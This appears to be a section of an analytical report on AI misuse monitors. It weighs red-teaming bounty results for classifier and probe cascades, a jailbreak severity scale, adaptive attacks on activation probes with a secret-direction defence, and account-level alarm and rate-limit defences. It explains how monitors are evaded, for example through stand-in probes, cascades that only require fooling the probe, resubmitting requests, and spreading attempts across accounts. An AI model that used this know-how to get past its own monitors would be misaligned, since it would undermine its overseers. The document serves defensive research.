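| One text classifier that judges the answer with its prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Cascade of a probe and a text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 |

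The newest system has the lowest rate, but a single discovery is a fragile basis for a comparison. Suppose the oldest and newest systems were in truth equally hard to break. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two would then have had a chance of 198 / (198 + 695), or 0.222, of turning up in the newest. The probability that the newest system would account for no more than one of them is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

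The data are weak evidence that the newest system improves on the oldest. A split at least this favourable to the newest system would occur about 15% of the time by luck alone. The 95% confidence interval for the newest system's true rate runs from under 1% of the oldest system's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

The cascade of two text classifiers is the better comparison for judging the probe, because Anthropic tested it under nearly the same rules. If the two systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the one with the probe about 51% of the time. The red-teaming therefore gives no real evidence that the probe made Claude harder to attack. It is consistent with the more modest claim that the probe reduced computation without an obvious loss of robustness.

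The evidence is slightly better for judging answers together with their prompts, as the three newer systems all do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If their true rate were the same as the oldest system's, a split this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. However, this grouping was chosen after seeing the results, which makes a low probability easier to find.

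All these calculations treat the queries as independent, but they are not, because a tester who finds one weakness may then find several related ones. The real uncertainty is therefore larger.

The hours of effort don't show which system is more robust either. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found its one vulnerability after 30 hours. On the oldest system, four attacks got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that these took 27 hours each on average. The single text classifier had one such attack, which took 100 hours. In the cascade of text classifiers, high-risk vulnerabilities took 33 hours on average. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the newest system has the longest time to a first discovery. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will tend to be quicker than a single one, even if the systems are equally robust.

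The test conditions also changed. The systems guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think the classifiers matter more than the model they protect. For the two cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with the grading criteria, and stopped charging credits for access. It also raised the rewards for universal attacks and lowered them for partial ones. The net effect of these changes is unknown, because better information should have helped the testers, while smaller rewards for partial attacks may have led them to report fewer.

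No attack got the newest system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. The same was true of the text cascade within the bounty programme, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. Whether testers find a jailbreak therefore depends as much on their skill and tools as on the system.

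A count of vulnerabilities also treats them as equally serious. Anthropic has proposed a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. It adds up scores for how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0 overall. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to the Log4Shell vulnerability would have been serious in December 2021, when nobody knew of the flaw. Today it would score 0, because every scanner detects the flaw.

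A shared scale would help with disputes over whether a jailbreak is real. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak after Claude Fable 5's launch and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. In both cases Anthropic is grading attacks on its own product, so outside graders would make such statements more convincing.

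### Are activations harder to fool than text?

An attacker can freely reword a request, but the model still has to represent its meaning to answer it. This is the main reason to hope that activation monitors are more robust than text classifiers. In *Activation Monitoring*, Patel and Wang (2024) found early support for this. Their activation monitors held up better than text classifiers at every level of access they tested, and the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors.

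Newer results support the claim for attacks that aren't designed to evade the monitor. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary probe on Qwen2.5-7B with Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on four families of existing jailbreaks. The probe's AUROC matched or beat that of both text classifiers on all four families. The probe also missed fewer harmful answers than either classifier on two of the four at a 1% false-positive rate.

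They then adapted the strongest of these attacks, giving the attacker a stand-in for each monitor but no view of the real monitor's alarms. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each monitor missed at a 1% false-positive rate:

| Monitor | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Ordinary probe | 75% | 93% |
| Probe with a secret direction | 68% | 37% |

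The ordinary probe went from better than the text classifiers to worse. The attack on it used a stand-in, a second probe that Aremu and colleagues had trained separately and that evidently learned much the same direction. The comparison favors the text classifiers, however, because the attacks on both used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard as the stand-in. Both classifiers are public, so a real attacker could use an exact copy.

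The last row is a defence designed for this situation. Aremu and colleagues draw a random direction w from a secret key, then fine-tune the monitored model so that its activations move towards w during harmful answers and away from it during benign ones. A second term in the training keeps the model's outputs close to what they were. The score of a token with activation h is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

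c = (h·w) / (‖h‖ ‖w‖)

and the monitor averages c over the answer, giving later tokens more weight. An attacker who knows the method can train a stand-in with another key, but two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so fooling one monitor does not reliably fool the other. Using four stand-ins at once did not help either. Only 16 of 1,000 candidate attacks got past all four, and 6 of those 16 got past a fifth monitor with a different key.

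The benefit is smaller than it first appears because an attacker can choose between the two columns. The ordinary attack works better against this monitor, so 68% is the fairer figure. The other three monitors miss between 88% and 93% at their worst. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's scores on most of seven benchmarks, with the largest drop, 2.2 points, on a coding test. Replacing a leaked key would mean fine-tuning the model again. Aremu and colleagues make no claim about attackers who can see the alarms, so their claims don't cover blocking requests, the most common use of a monitor.

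On Gemini, the prompted text classifier also did better than the selected probe on the adaptive test, missing about half as many attacks. The newer studies do not support the general claim that activations are harder to fool. A probe's advantage seems to last as long as attackers are not targeting it. The finding that has held up best since 2024 is that probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. The evidence for this also comes mostly from attacks that were not designed to beat the two combined.

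### Defences around the probe

Combining a probe with a text classifier should make an attacker's task harder, since the same request has to evade both. In a cascade, though, the attacker only has to evade the probe, because the classifier runs only on requests the probe flags.

To close this gap, an operator could send the classifier a random 1% of those exchanges, which would add little to its load. Each attempt would have only a 1% chance of being checked, but someone who makes 500 attempts would have a 99.3% chance of having at least one checked.

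Kramár and colleagues warn that if a monitor uses randomness to decide whether to let a request through, people can resend the request until it gets through. This is a reason not to choose between pairs of cascade thresholds at random.

Tracking flags by account can reveal an attacker through failed attempts. The attack Davies and colleagues developed is hard to stop within a single exchange, but it sets off many flags along the way, so they recommend monitoring across requests. Suppose a benign user has 1,000 exchanges a month, each with an independent 0.05% chance of a false alarm. The chance of five or more alarms is about 0.017%, or 1 user in 5,800. A person searching for a jailbreak who sets off an alarm on one attempt in ten would reach five alarms after about 50 attempts.

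A security analyst may set off five alarms in an afternoon, so reaching the limit should lead to a review or a check of the user's credentials before the operator closes the account.

Limiting repeated attempts works in the same way. Suppose a monitor stops 90% of an attacker's varied attempts, and the operator closes an account at its third alarm. The attacker then has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting through before losing the account. With ten accounts, the chance rises to 96%. A limit therefore does little unless opening a new account is slow or expensive, or the operator can tell that several accounts belong to the same person.

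The dispute over Fable 5's hidden safeguards showed that silent alarms keep attackers from learning but also leave legitimate users uninformed. Aremu and colleagues acknowledge that covert monitoring risks becoming opaque surveillance and may enforce policies that users would want to contest. A reasonable compromise is to tell users in advance that monitoring takes place, notify them of any block or switch to a weaker model when it happens, and never reveal the score. Alarms that lead only to logging can stay silent, as long as users can appeal before the operator acts against their accounts.

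Some safeguards do not depend on the monitor. Anthropic's 2025 report on its safeguards describes a bug bounty for universal jailbreaks, rapid responses for when someone finds one, and outside firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. Anthropic exempts some vetted customers from its classifiers, so a stolen login from one of them would get around the monitor without any jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding software could also act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was, so they recommend testing the whole system from end to end.
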